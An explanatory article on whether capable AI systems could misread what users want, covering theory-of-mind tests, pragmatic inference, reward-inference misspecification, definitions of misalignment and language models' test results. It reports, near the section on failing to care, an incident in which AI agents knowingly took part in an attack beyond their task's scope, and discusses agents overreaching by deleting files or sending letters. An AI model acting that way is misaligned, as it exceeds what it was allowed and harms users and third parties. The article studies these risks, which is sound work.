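# Weak theory of mind in capable AI systems as an alignment risk

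## What is theory of mind, and what is a selective deficit?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to oneself and others, and to predict behaviour from them. People use it constantly, mostly without noticing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of an onlooker who sees a woman searching through her purse and assumes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, that she thinks is inside. Psychologists have studied this ability in apes, children and adults for almost fifty years. It now matters for AI systems too, because they carry out long tasks for people, who seldom write out everything they want. A system could be very good at the work but poor at estimating what the person who set it believes, knows and wants. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, has to ask whether such an uneven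 system exists and what harm it might do.

The systems at issue are language models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer. A reasoning model has additional training in problem solving and writes intermediate text, called its thinking, before it answers. Many models can run with thinking on or off. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file system or a mailbox, over many steps, so a wrong guess about the user may lead it to delete a file as well as give a poor reply.

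### The false-belief task

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who wanted to know whether a chimpanzee has one. They said an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe these states directly, and because whoever infers them can use them to predict what others will do. Their chimpanzee, Sarah, watched videotapes of a person struggling to get bananas that were out of reach, and then chose between two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials.

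Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah was attributing to the actor a purpose and knowledge of how to achieve it. They admitted that this experiment alone could not rule out that she was completing a familiar sequence or picking what she would have done herself.

Experiments of this kind have a further gap, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others pointed out at the time, in that an observer can predict correctly where someone will search without considering what that person believes. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) illustrates this with a piece of chocolate. Suppose the chocolate is in the basket and somebody hungry comes looking for food. An observer who knows where the chocolate is will correctly predict that the searcher goes to the basket, even if the observer ignores the searcher's beliefs. More generally, an observer who tracks only the world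 predicts that the searcher will go where the object is, while an observer who tracks the searcher's mind predicts that the searcher will go where they believe it is. These predictions differ only when the searcher's belief is false.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a test for children on this reasoning in 1983. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, simplified it into what is now the standard version, the Sally-Anne task:

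1. A doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket.
2. Sally leaves.
3. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box.
4. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

The right answer is the basket. A child who answers "the box" has given the marble's location, *w*, when the question was about *b*. Control questions, such as where the marble is now and where it was at the beginning, check whether the child has followed the story. Children usually start passing false-belief tasks between the ages of three and five. Simply Psychology's *What Is Theory Of Mind In Psychology?* reports that a meta-analysis of 178 studies confirmed this pattern. Some researchers have claimed that infants already understand false beliefs, but large replications found the effects weak and inconsistent.

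Sally's belief about the marble is a first-order belief, a belief about the world. A second-order belief is a belief about someone else's belief. If Sally had secretly watched Anne through the keyhole, Sally would know that the marble was in the box, but Anne would still think that Sally believed it was in the basket. Children can reason about second-order beliefs at about six or seven. Beliefs can be nested further ("Mary knows that John thinks that..."), though Premack and Woodruff remarked that about four steps are enough to make people uncomfortable.

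Bloom and German's main complaint is that failing a false-belief task is much less informative than passing one. To pass the Sally-Anne task, a child has to keep track of two characters and two locations, understand that the question is where Sally *will* look and not where she *should* look, and resist answering with the object's true location. Children who fail may still know a good deal about other minds. In an experiment by Daniela O'Neill, two-year-olds watched someone put a toy on a high shelf and later asked a parent to get it down. They named the toy and gestured towards it more often if the parent had been out of the room when the toy was put there. So they adjusted to what the parent knew, though children that age can't pass the Sally-Anne task. Bloom and German conclude that the false-belief task measures a single, difficult aspect of theory of mind.

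### Perspective-taking and the director task

Perspective-taking means working out what another person can see, knows or takes for granted from their position. Psychologists distinguish two levels of visual perspective-taking. *Error rate on the director's task* (Legg, Olivier and colleagues, 2017) defines Level 1 as understanding *what* someone can or cannot see, and Level 2 as understanding *how* things look to them. For example, knowing that a screen hides a ball from another person is Level 1, while knowing that a yellow ball looks orange to them through red plastic is Level 2. Children acquire Level 2 later than Level 1.

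The director task tests whether people use such knowledge when they follow instructions. A participant and a "director" face each other across a set of shelves, and some slots have backs that block the director's view. In an example from Rubio Fernandez (2017), the director asks for the small candle. There are three candles, and only the participant can see the smallest, so the director must mean the middle one. Yet in many studies, participants have tended to consider the smallest candle first, and sometimes to reach for it.

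These were ordinary adults, who have little trouble with false-belief tasks. To find out where their errors come from, Legg and colleagues ran three versions of the task online: a Level 1 version with opaque barriers, a Level 2 version with red translucent ones, and a version without a director, in which participants followed a rule about the barriers. The mean error rates were 16.7%, 10.0% and 3.9%, respectively. The rule required the same clicks as perspective-taking, so the extra errors in the first two versions had something to do with having another person's view to consider. But if people had been working out that view wrongly, the Level 2 version should have produced more errors than the Level 1 version, and it did not. The analysis also covered only participants who could mark every slot that a barrier affected at the end of the experiment, so those who clicked on the wrong mug did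 so despite knowing what the barriers did.

Wang, Ciranova and colleagues (2020), in *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?*, explain such errors with a three-stage model: a listener calculates the other person's perspective, stores it, and uses it to interpret what that person says. They suspected that the errors arise at the last stage. In their first experiment, all participants heard that the director could not see certain objects and so could not be asking for them. Half also heard a worked example: if she asks for the short torch, she must mean this one, because she cannot see the shorter one. The example greatly reduced errors. A second experiment tested the two parts of the example separately. Telling listeners which object the director must mean helped significantly, but warning them against the tempting object did not. So an adult can have the concept of a perspective,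 know what the other person's perspective is, and still fail to use it to interpret what that person says, a weakness that a false-belief test would not reveal.

### Pragmatic inference

In the director task the listener has to find the right object, but in ordinary conversation the listener often has to work out the message too. Pragmatic inference is the step from what a speaker literally said to what the speaker meant, and the philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of it. In one of his examples, a passer-by tells a motorist who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner. Literally, the passer-by has only said where a garage is. But the motorist assumes that the passer-by understands his problem and is trying to help, and so would be unlikely to mention the garage unless he thought it was open and had petrol to sell. The motorist therefore takes him to mean that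 he can get petrol there. Grice called this unspoken content an implicature. It is not part of the sentence itself, since the passer-by could add "but it's closed on Sundays" without contradicting himself.

The motorist attributes a belief or an intention to the passer-by at every step of the reasoning. A person or machine with weak theory of mind might therefore tend to take instructions too literally.

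### Single and double dissociations

Someone who does badly on tests like these may have a problem with theory of mind or with something more general. To find out which, neuropsychologists, who study the effects of brain damage on the mind, usually look for a dissociation, a pattern in which one ability is impaired while another stays intact.

A patient who, after a stroke, no longer recognises familiar faces but reads as well as before shows a single dissociation. This pattern does not establish that recognising faces and reading depend on separate abilities, because both may depend on one general capacity, with face recognition needing more of it. If the stroke left the patient with enough of that capacity to pass a reading test but too little to pass a face test, the dissociation shows only that the face test is harder.

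Now suppose another patient recognises faces but cannot read. On the one-capacity account, this patient would need a *g* of at least *f* but below *r*, which is impossible if *f* is greater than *r*. The two patients form a double dissociation, and no difference in difficulty between the tests can explain them both. Neuropsychologists therefore value double dissociations highly. They do not prove that the mind contains two self-contained modules, however, because each test draws on several abilities, scores vary by chance, and patients compensate for injury in different ways.

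A selective deficit is a weakness in one ability that is larger than the person's or system's general level of ability would predict. A four-year-old who fails a second-order belief task does not have a selective deficit, because most four-year-olds fail it.

Researchers often have no patient with the opposite pattern, so they rely on control tasks that closely resemble the critical test but don't require the ability in question. For false beliefs, the best-known control is the false-photograph task. Someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. As in the Sally-Anne task, the right answer is out of date and the child's knowledge of the current scene can interfere, but nobody has a false belief. Bloom and German report that three-year-olds fail both tasks, so their trouble with the Sally-Anne task may have little to do with beliefs as such.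 Older autistic children pass the photograph task but fail the false-belief task, which Bloom and German took as a sign that these children do have a specific problem with false beliefs. This is still a single dissociation, but it is stronger than usual because the control task is hard enough that three-year-olds fail it.

### Autism and the deficit reading

The idea of a selective deficit in theory of mind comes mainly from research on autism. Baron-Cohen and colleagues gave the Sally-Anne task to twenty autistic children and to comparison groups of normally developing children and children with Down's syndrome. Only one in five of the autistic children passed. The children with Down's syndrome did better despite having general learning difficulties, so low general ability did not seem to explain the autistic children's failures. The researchers concluded that autistic children lack a theory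 of mind, and textbooks repeated this for decades, often calling the deficit "mindblindness".

Later work has challenged that conclusion, and *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (Gernsbacher and Yergeau, 2019) collects the evidence against it. Many autistic people pass the tests, and many other groups tend to fail them, including deaf children and children with specific language impairment. Language ability explains much of this. In one study, vocabulary accounted for nearly three quarters of the variance in false-belief scores, and in studies that compared autistic with non-autistic participants, it predicted the scores better than autism did. Key findings also failed to replicate. An early experiment in which children put pictures of intentional actions in order reported a gap of about 1.7 standard deviations between the groups. Four other teams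 repeated it and found a pooled gap of 0.04.

Gernsbacher and Yergeau also found that scores on different tests barely correlate. If two tests measure the same ability, people who do well on one should tend to do well on the other. For two popular tests, one using short stories and the other photographs of eyes, the average correlation across 27 samples was 0.089, close to zero. The philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026) draws a harsher conclusion in *Autistic people are not mind blind*, arguing that researchers protected the theory from refutation by calling a test too easy when autistic people passed it, and by widening the definition when the results still did not fit.

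*Do autistic people have degrees of disability in 'theory of mind'?*, a commentary on LaCroix's work, defends the deficit reading. It cites many meta-analyses that together show that autistic people have, on average, some degree of disability in theory of mind. This is much weaker than the 1985 claim that autistic children lack a theory of mind. An autistic child who passes the Sally-Anne task would disprove the 1985 claim but is compatible with a difference in averages. However, the poor agreement between the tests is a problem for both claims, because it leaves unclear what the tests measure.

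Another objection is that the deficit reading places the fault in one person, though a misunderstanding involves two. Milton named this the "double empathy problem" in *On the ontological status of autism* (2012). Writing as an autistic scholar, he grants that autistic people often lack insight into how non-autistic people see things, but insists that non-autistic people equally lack insight into how autistic people see things. He writes that non-autistic people are often wildly wrong when they guess at an autistic person's mental states. He adds that many autistic people may understand the majority better than the majority understands them, since they have to live in its world. LaCroix cites studies in which non-autistic people were just as poor at reading autistic people's expressions as autistic people were at reading theirs.

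In *The double empathy problem*, Livingston, Hargitai and Shah (2024) argue that researchers have defined the concept poorly and confuse it with other ideas, and they advise against applying it in clinical practice for now. *Nuances of Double Empathy in Autistic and Non-Autistic People*, a recent preprint in which participants judged people on video, reports only partial support for the concept.

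Human diagnoses should not be used as models of AI systems, because a language model has no childhood or neurology and learned about people from text. Gernsbacher and Yergeau object to an older literature that classed autistic people "together with robots and chimpanzees", and likening AI systems to autistic people is no better. The same test score can also mean different things for a child and a model. Poor vocabulary explains many children's failures but probably not a model's, and a model's training data may contain the Sally-Anne story many times over. The logic of control tasks and dissociations still applies to models, because it concerns tests rather than brains. Milton's observation that misunderstanding involves two parties also applies. An instruction may go wrong because the model misjudged the user or because the user misjudged what the model could know, and the resulting mistake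 can look the same.

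## How could a capable system carry out instructions well and still misread what people want?

The worry that a system could be excellent at its work and poor at reading the people it works for rests on an argument with five premises:

1. Instructions underdetermine intentions. The same words fit several things that the speaker might want.
2. Choosing among these takes a model of the speaker: an estimate of what this person believes and wants, and of how they tend to put it.
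3. Skill at carrying out tasks need not bring such a model with it.
4. The more skilled the system, the more consequential its wrong readings.
5. Tests that state every requirement never call on the model of the speaker, so a weakness in it does not affect the scores.

If all five hold, developers could build a system that does very well on tests, trust it with bigger tasks because of its scores, and discover the weakness only through intent misreading. Intent misreading means acting on a wrong estimate of what the person giving an instruction wants or permits.

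An instruction can leave out part of what the user wants. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) gives the example of a user who types "Help me file my tax return". The user may want to find a tax adviser, fill in the form, or learn how filing works. Adding requirements narrows the specification gap, the difference between the requirements a user states and those the task has, but it is hard to close the gap that way. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary wish-granting machine with a button that users can press if they regret a wish. The machine avoids any future in which the user presses the button, so a burning beam falls on the user before they can reach it.

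Premise 2 is mostly conceptual, though a system might manage with fixed rules, such as "always ask before deleting anything", without estimating what any particular person wants. But a good rule of this kind summarizes what people usually want, so somebody had to model people to write it.

Premise 3 is empirical and the most open to dispute. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and predicting such text well may require knowing a lot about people. But training on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers rewards a model for solving the problem as stated, which doesn't require inferring anyone's unstated wishes. Premise 4 is partly arithmetic, as an example below shows, and partly empirical, since developers may add more safeguards to a more skilled system. Premise 5 is true by definition of a fully specified test, but how much developers rely on such tests is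 an empirical question.

### Reading an instruction as a calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, makes the idea of a speaker model exact:

P(intent | words) ∝ P(words | intent) × P(intent)

The term on the left, the posterior, is the probability of an intention once the listener has heard the words. P(intent), the prior, is its probability beforehand. P(words | intent), the likelihood, is the probability that a person with this intention would have chosen these words. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The listener multiplies the likelihood by the prior for each possible intention, then scales the results so that they add up to one. The prior describes what people want, and the likelihood describes how they talk. A listener can get either one wrong, and neither depends on how well the listener can carry out the request.

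The likelihood has to come from somewhere. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, derive it from Grice's idea that speakers try to be helpful. Their rational speech act model has three parts:

- A literal listener, L₀, rules out every state of the world *w* in which the utterance *u* is false, and otherwise keeps the prior: L₀(w | u) ∝ [1 if *u* is true in *w*, otherwise 0] × P(w).
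- A speaker, S, prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to the truth: S(u | w) ∝ exp(α log L₀(w | u)). The number α expresses how consistently the speaker picks the most informative utterance.
- A pragmatic listener, L, applies Bayes' rule to that speaker: L(w | u) ∝ S(u | w) × P(w).

Goodman and Frank illustrate the model with three faces. One has a hat and glasses, one has only glasses, and one has neither. The speaker says "my friend has glasses", and her only alternative is "my friend has a hat". To the literal listener, "glasses" fits two faces equally well, so each gets a probability of 1/2, while "hat" would identify one face with certainty. With α = 1, a speaker whose friend has both would therefore say "hat" two thirds of the time and "glasses" one third of the time. A speaker whose friend has only glasses would always say "glasses". The pragmatic listener compares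 these two probabilities of saying "glasses", 1 and 1/3, and gives the face with only glasses a probability of 3/4. Most people share the intuition that she would have mentioned the hat if she had meant the friend wearing it.

Now suppose the listener assumes a more exacting speaker, with α = 5. Such a speaker would use "glasses" to describe the friend with both only once in 33 times, so the listener's confidence rises from 75% to 97%. Only the listener's assumption about the speaker has changed, since the words, their literal meaning and the prior are the same.

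The model describes listeners well. In one experiment, participants divided $100 in bets among the possible referents of an utterance, and the model's predictions closely matched their average bets. Goodman and Frank say that the model describes what listeners assume about speakers, and that how rational speakers are is a separate question. Real speakers work under time pressure and make mistakes. They also save effort, which an extended version of the model represents as a penalty on each utterance. If an exception takes ten words to state, people will often leave it out and trust the listener to infer it.

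Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant, CLIPS, that interprets instructions in this way. It models the human as someone who has a goal, plans both partners' actions, and sometimes puts part of the plan into words. For each possible goal, CLIPS computes such a plan, and a language model estimates how likely a person with that plan would be to say what the human said. CLIPS also uses the human's actions as evidence. It then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across the possible goals, weighted by their probability. In one puzzle, the human asks for the red key when there are several. An assistant that uses only the words may fetch any of them, whereas CLIPS fetches the one that fits the human's likely plan.

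In this puzzle world and in a simulated household, CLIPS was more accurate and more helpful than an assistant that used a language model to follow instructions literally. It also beat GPT-4V, a leading model of the time, and the inferences CLIPS made came close to those of human raters. The comparison with the literal assistant supports premise 2, because both used a language model to interpret the words but only CLIPS had a model of the person. However, the researchers gave CLIPS a complete list of what the human might want (four gems in the puzzle and between six and twelve tasks in the household), and an assistant working in a user's mailbox or file system would not have such a list.

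### The old backups

A user tells an agent to delete the old backups. They may mean all of them, or only those that a newer backup has replaced. Suppose both meanings are equally likely, and that the agent gains 10 points for acting on the right one, loses 50 for acting on the wrong one, and loses 1 for asking the user, after which it acts correctly.

Two agents face this choice. The cautious agent has a realistic speaker model, in which the user would say these words with probability 0.7 if they meant all the backups and 0.3 if they meant only the superseded ones. The overconfident agent assumes that people state every exception, so it puts these probabilities at 0.99 and 0.01. Because the priors are equal, these likelihoods are also each agent's posterior probabilities.

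| | Cautious agent | Overconfident agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the user means all backups | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Expected value of deleting them all, by the agent's own estimate | −8 | 9.4 |
| Value of asking first | 9 | 9 |
| What the agent does | Asks | Deletes |
| True expected value of what it does | 9 | −8 |

For the cautious agent, deleting everything has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, so it asks. For the overconfident agent, the expected value is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.4, slightly more than the 9 points for asking, so it deletes. With these payoffs, an agent should ask unless it is more than 98.3% sure. The overconfident agent weighs gains and losses correctly but is wrong about how people talk. Being wrong about what people want could do the same damage. An agent with the realistic likelihoods but a prior of 0.98 for "all" would also end up about 99% sure.

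So far both agents have carried out their choices perfectly. Suppose instead that execution succeeds with probability *q*, and that a failed attempt is worth 0. On a fully specified test task, where the user has said exactly which backups to delete, both agents score 10*q* on average. On the ambiguous instruction, the overconfident agent causes 8*q* points of harm on average. If training raises *q* from 0.5 to 0.95, the overconfident agent's test score rises from 5 to 9.5 and its harm from 4 to 7.6. The cautious agent has the same test score at every *q*, so someone who watches only the scores will see both agents improve steadily and can't tell them apart.

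The payoffs are simplified. In practice, an agent could delete the superseded backups, which the user wants gone on either reading, and ask about the rest. But an agent will look for such a compromise only if it takes the other reading seriously, and the overconfident agent gives that reading a one in a hundred chance of being right.

### Learning wants from a wrong model of behaviour

The backup example, with its two possible intentions and invented numbers, is a simple case of a problem studied in inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what someone wants from what they do. The learner represents the person's wants as a reward function, which gives a number to each thing they might do in each situation. It also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how rewards lead to actions, so that it can reason backwards from the actions to the rewards. One common assumption is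 Boltzmann rationality, which says that people usually choose the better action but sometimes make mistakes, and make fewer when more is at stake. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the real relation between people's preferences and actions is far more complex than any of the standard models, and that outside narrow domains no model will ever be entirely right. It therefore matters how much damage a slightly wrong model does.

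A capable system can misread what people want if it has the wrong model of how they make decisions. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates a short-sighted person on a grid who goes to the reward at the bottom because they look only a few steps ahead and never notice the one at the top. A learner that assumes this person is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the bottom reward is worth nearly as much as the top one, or more. Across the paper's simulations, using the wrong behavioural model harmed the inference much more than the irrationality itself did. A learner that knew how a person was irrational could still work out what they wanted.

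Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the model of the human guarantees a small error in the inferred reward. Their first theorem shows that it does not when actions can vary continuously. For any set of observed actions, there is a possible human who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. But to construct this human, they had to put the deviations at exactly the actions the learner observed, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

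Their second theorem is more encouraging. It assumes a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that as the reward for something rises, an option that has become less appealing does not become more appealing again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this condition, the expected error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the error in the human model, so a more accurate model lowers the limit on the reward error. Hong and colleagues concede that some simple navigation problems violate the condition, but the pattern held in their experiments. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad, and the learner had to infer where the pad was. The players did not allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways.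 As the researchers changed the learner's model of the player from a near-perfect pilot to something closer to these real players, its estimate of the pad's position steadily improved.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues measured error as the numerical distance between two reward functions. By that measure, a reward function with tiny values is very close to its exact negative, yet the two rank all courses of action in opposite order. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that depends on the ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that if the learner is wrong about the person's discount rate, which sets how much less future rewards count, there is no guarantee that the error will stay below 0.5, however small the mistake about the rate. At 0.5,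 the inferred reward is almost unrelated to the true one. The same holds if the learner is wrong about how actions change the world.

Many different reward functions lead to identical behaviour at a given discount rate. If the learner has the rate right, it can pick any of them, because they all rank courses of action the same way. But if the rate is slightly off, functions that looked interchangeable can rank those courses of action completely differently.

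Hong and colleagues also studied mistaken discount rates and found that small mistakes did little harm. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assumed that only one reward function fits the data best, and in their experiments the learner had to find a single number, such as the position of the pad. Skalse and Abate allowed any reward function at all. They say that restricting the possibilities might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward function is still included. So a slightly wrong model of people is fairly safe if the learner already knows roughly what they might want, and potentially disastrous if it doesn't. An agent choosing between two readings of "old backups" is in the safer position if it has thought of both, while an agent with a long, open-ended task is closer to the situation that Skalse and Abate describe.

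In their analysis, a learner that uses the Boltzmann model and misjudges only how consistently people choose the better option still recovers the right ranking. But this assumes the learner has seen what the person would do in every situation. An agent with only one sentence to go on can be misled by the same kind of error, as in the game with the three faces, where a wrong α turned a reasonable guess into near certainty.

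Language models have made errors of roughly this kind. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions of GPT-4o and other models of the time with a large dataset of human decisions, and found that the models predicted more rational choices than people actually make. But the models' inferences from other people's choices resembled those of human participants. The study shows that capable models can have a distorted picture of human behaviour, but not that this makes them worse than people at understanding others. It also concerned decisions rather than instructions.

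More observation would not necessarily solve the problem. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner guided only by a preference for simple explanations cannot recover both what a person wants and how the person acts on those wants from behaviour alone. Somebody who walks past a cake may not want it, or may want it and not have seen it. The learner also has to assume something about people, so a system could become very good at predicting what people do and still be wrong about what they want. This somewhat supports premise 3, although people face the same problem and usually work out what others want.

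### Failing to infer, failing to use and failing to care

If an agent deletes backups that its user wanted to keep, it may have misjudged how likely the user was to want them, failed to use that estimate when choosing what to do, or assigned the wrong values to the possible outcomes.

The overconfident agent had the wrong probabilities and failed to infer the intention. Street describes a more dramatic case. A user complains about their boss, and the system takes this as a wish to quit and sends a letter of resignation. The user only wanted a new project explained.

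Another agent may infer the intention and then fail to use it. If asked what the user probably meant, it would answer that there is a 30% chance the user wants to keep some of the backups, but it doesn't use this estimate when it picks its next command. Adults in the director task made a similar error when they clicked the wrong object despite knowing which slots the director could not see.

The remaining possibility is that the agent estimates the user's wishes correctly, takes them into account, and deletes the backups anyway because it values the outcomes differently, perhaps putting a high value on free disk space and none on lost files. Going beyond what a person wants while correctly representing what they want is knowing overreach. People who write about AI safety have long illustrated this with a genie who knows what the wisher means but doesn't care. They argue that intelligence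 improves a system's picture of the world, including what people want, without necessarily changing its aims. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes an example from a recent incident in which OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent understood the limits of its task and noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope", but it added that the task was impossible otherwise and that its peers were doing it, and went on.

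These faults need different remedies. A better model of people would help the overconfident agent but not one that ignores its own estimates. It might make an agent with the wrong payoffs more dangerous, because understanding people well would make it better at deceiving them.

Some failures to infer an intention have causes other than a weak theory of mind. Goodman and Frank describe an experiment in which most five-year-olds accepted the statement that some of the horses jumped over the fence, although all three horses had jumped. An adult would object that the speaker should have said "all". Even three-year-olds show signs of reasoning about why a speaker chose one word over another in games where the alternatives are simple objects in plain view. Some theorists therefore think that the five-year-olds can reason this way but don't connect "some" with "all". Similarly, an agent might misread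 "old backups" because it needs to learn something about backups rather than about people, namely that an old backup can hold the only copy of a file.

### Does misreading count as misalignment?

Researchers disagree about whether a system that misreads its user is misaligned or merely mistaken. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Christiano means this to describe the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. By this definition, an AI that buys apples because it thinks the operator likes them, when the operator really prefers oranges, is still aligned because it was trying to do what the operator wanted. Teaching it that the operator prefers oranges would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Christiano repeated the definition in a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast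 AXRP.

Christiano also considers whether the AI should ask the user. An aligned AI would decide this from its best guesses about how important the choice is, how sure it already is and how annoying the question would be, and these guesses can be wrong too. The overconfident agent in the backup example guesses wrong in this way, so it would count as aligned on his definition even though it destroys files its user needs.

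He draws the line there because he thinks that understanding what people want is much less urgent than getting AI systems to try to do it, and that the two problems probably call for quite different techniques. He grants that a broader definition would be defensible.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reserves "misalignment" for cases where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and calls harm the system does not realise it is causing a "mistake". A footnote acknowledges that this definition of misalignment covers only some of the concerns that others include under alignment. The paper considers severe harm from mistakes significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, partly because mistakes involve no adversary and ordinary safety engineering can deal with them.

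This is a serious objection to the hazard argument. If an agent often misread its users, they would complain, and its developer would find the fault even if every formal test had missed it. The hazard argument is stronger for misreadings that are rare, irreversible or unnoticed by users. In those cases, ordinary engineering depends on tests that require the missing inference to reveal the fault, and by premise 5, fully specified tests don't require it.

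Others define misalignment as a departure from what people intended, regardless of what the system knew. Großmann cites such definitions that OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, adopted in 2026. They cover unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour, whether or not it causes harm. Under these definitions, the overconfident agent is misaligned.

Christiano's definition is hard to use in practice because it requires knowing what an AI system is trying to do, and he admits that it is unclear how words like "intention" and "motive" apply to an AI system. The definition also works poorly in extreme cases. If a system's idea of what its user wants were badly wrong and no correction ever changed it, it would make little sense to say the system was trying to do what the user wants.

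A definition based on departure from intent avoids the question of motives, but it needs a reliable account of what the user intended. Großmann warns that nobody can observe intentions directly and that people can easily reconstruct them afterwards. After a bad outcome, almost anything can be described as unintended. He compares this with the law of negligence, which judges an action by what the person could have known at the time, not by how things turned out. A user who has lost the only copy of a file will say they meant the superseded backups, even if they had not thought about it. To test an agent fairly on such an instruction, the tester has to write down, before the agent starts, which backups the user wants to keep.

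## How do language models do on false-belief and perspective-taking tests?

Leading language models pass the Sally-Anne task and close variants of it almost every time. They do much worse when a story departs from the familiar pattern in certain small ways, when a question concerns what someone used to believe, or when they have to work out how a scene looks from another position. It is less clear how many of these failures come from weak theory of mind, since poor spatial reasoning, ambiguous questions or gaps in knowledge of the physical world could explain several of them.

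### The early dispute

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved 93% of a set of false-belief tasks. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts this at the level of a nine-year-old child. Nobody had trained the model for such tasks, and Kosinski suggested that the ability might have emerged by itself. He then ran a stricter test with forty new tasks, written by a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis. Even the more capable GPT-4 did only about as well as six-year-olds on these.

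The psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to a false-belief test could make a model fail it. In one standard task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", cannot see inside, and so believes that it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered as if the character believed the label. Other small changes produced similar errors, and Ullman concluded that whatever was inside the models was "probably not Theory-of-Mind". Natalie Shapira and colleagues also found that small changes to such tests made models fail. They named their paper after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious signals from its questioners.

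In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a large collection of tests. GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and beat them on tests of irony and other non-literal speech. But the tests came from earlier publications, and Keller and Eisenmann note that GPT-4's training data probably included them. When another team wrote questions from scratch, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people.

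### Altered stories on newer models

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. Every model passed the first-order Sally-Anne stories. Grok-3-mini made the only error on the second-order stories, when it mixed up what two characters knew. The researchers then wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles, because newer models might have seen his originals.

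The models handled most of these alterations well. In one story, Jake puts children's toys in a shoe box, closes it, and writes "nike shoes" on it, so he knows what is inside. With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, then changed its answer when the researchers asked why. With thinking on, it got all the stories of this type right.

Nearly every model still failed on two alterations. With the transparent container, GPT-5 scored half marks and the others scored zero. When objects were put *on* things instead of *in* them, every model scored zero. For example, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The flower is in plain view, so Adu will see it on returning. Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest.

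That remark suggests that Claude recognised a familiar pattern and gave its usual answer. De Haan and colleagues think it more likely that the models had trouble picturing the room. If so, the models can infer what Adu believes once they know what Adu sees, but they can't work out what Adu sees from where the flower is. Keller and Eisenmann describe some support for this explanation from Pi and colleagues (2025), who examined models' errors on Ullman's tasks. Many of the errors came from poor knowledge of the physical world, and disappeared when the researchers spelled out what a transparent bag allows a person to see. This evidence is not decisive, because spelling that out also signals that the story is unusual, which would help a model that had been relying on the pattern.

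True-belief stories provide another check. In these the character watches the object move, so the right answer is the new location. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results that another team obtained with older models on a reworded set of Sally-Anne stories:

| | False-belief stories | True-belief stories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% | 68% |
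| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64% |
| Always naming the original location | 100% | 0% | 50% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini's score on false beliefs rose from mediocre to almost perfect, but its score on true beliefs fell by the same amount. It seems to have become more likely to assume that a character was mistaken, without getting better at telling when. A test with only false-belief stories would have shown this as a great improvement. The larger o1 did not get worse on true beliefs as its effort rose, so the decline is not a general effect of more reasoning.

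### Nested beliefs and beliefs that change

Language models seem to have little trouble with beliefs nested inside one another. Winnie Street and colleagues found that GPT-4 reached adult level on higher-order tasks, and that Google's Flan-PaLM came close. De Haan and colleagues asked true-or-false questions about stories, with mental states nested two to five deep. All the models scored perfectly at the fourth and fifth levels, but four of the five set-ups lost marks at the third. The errors fell on the same few questions, so those questions were probably hard for some reason other than depth.

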